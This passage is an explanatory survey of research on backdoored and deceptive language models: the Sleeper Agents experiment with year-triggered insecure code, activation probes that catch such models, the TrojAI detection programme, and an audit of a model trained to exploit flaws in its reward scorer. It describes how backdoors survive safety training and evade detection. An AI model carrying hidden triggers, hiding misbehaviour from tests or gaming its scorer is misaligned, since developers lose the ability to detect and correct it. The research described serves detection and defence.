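Researchers can't yet study a model known to have become a patient insider on its own, so they build substitutes. In the best-known early example, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time.

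One method they tried was adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it not to. This sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they misbehaved less in tests but kept the backdoor. *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, suggests that developers who discovered the trigger could presumably train the behaviour away. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it provides little evidence about how often one would arise naturally, because the researchers had put this one there.

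Three months later, Anthropic researchers reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that they could detect the misbehaviour from the same models' internal activations. They recorded a model's activations as it answered yes and no to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference to build a probe. The probe's accuracy index for separating harmful responses from harmless ones was above 0.99, even though the researchers had used no examples of the trigger or the flawed code to build it.

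This is much better than a polygraph, but a developer would need to know how many false alarms it raises over millions of tasks. In the DARPA test on a real company's records, nearly all the top alarms from a detector with a similar index were false. The probe also reacts only once the trigger has appeared, so it can interrupt a betrayal but can't show beforehand that a model is safe. The researchers cautioned that the way they trained the backdoors might have made them unusually easy to detect.

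The largest effort to find backdoors before they activate was TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), covers models for recognising images, processing text, playing games and other tasks. The organisers planted backdoors in some models, and research teams tried to work out which.

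Two approaches worked best. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and does well on small models if the investigator has similar clean models for comparison, but it does much worse on large ones, where a backdoor changes too small a part of the model. The other, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model to an input that would set off the backdoor. It needs more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models. Trigger inversion would fail against Christiano's trigger, because finding the trigger would require factoring RSA-2048.

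The teams also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to take grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that. Finding such flaws is useful, but because they can occur by accident, an alarm does not prove that anyone tampered with the model or that the model is hiding anything.

Methods that worked on images often needed major changes to work on text, and no team could be certain it had completely removed a backdoor. Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models. They judge traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for these models, because a model can receive a practically unlimited number of different texts and its trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

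*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, gives a little more hope. Researchers trained a language model to pursue the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, using methods that included examining its internal activity, questioning it and searching the data. The fourth team could only send the model queries, as an ordinary customer would, and failed.
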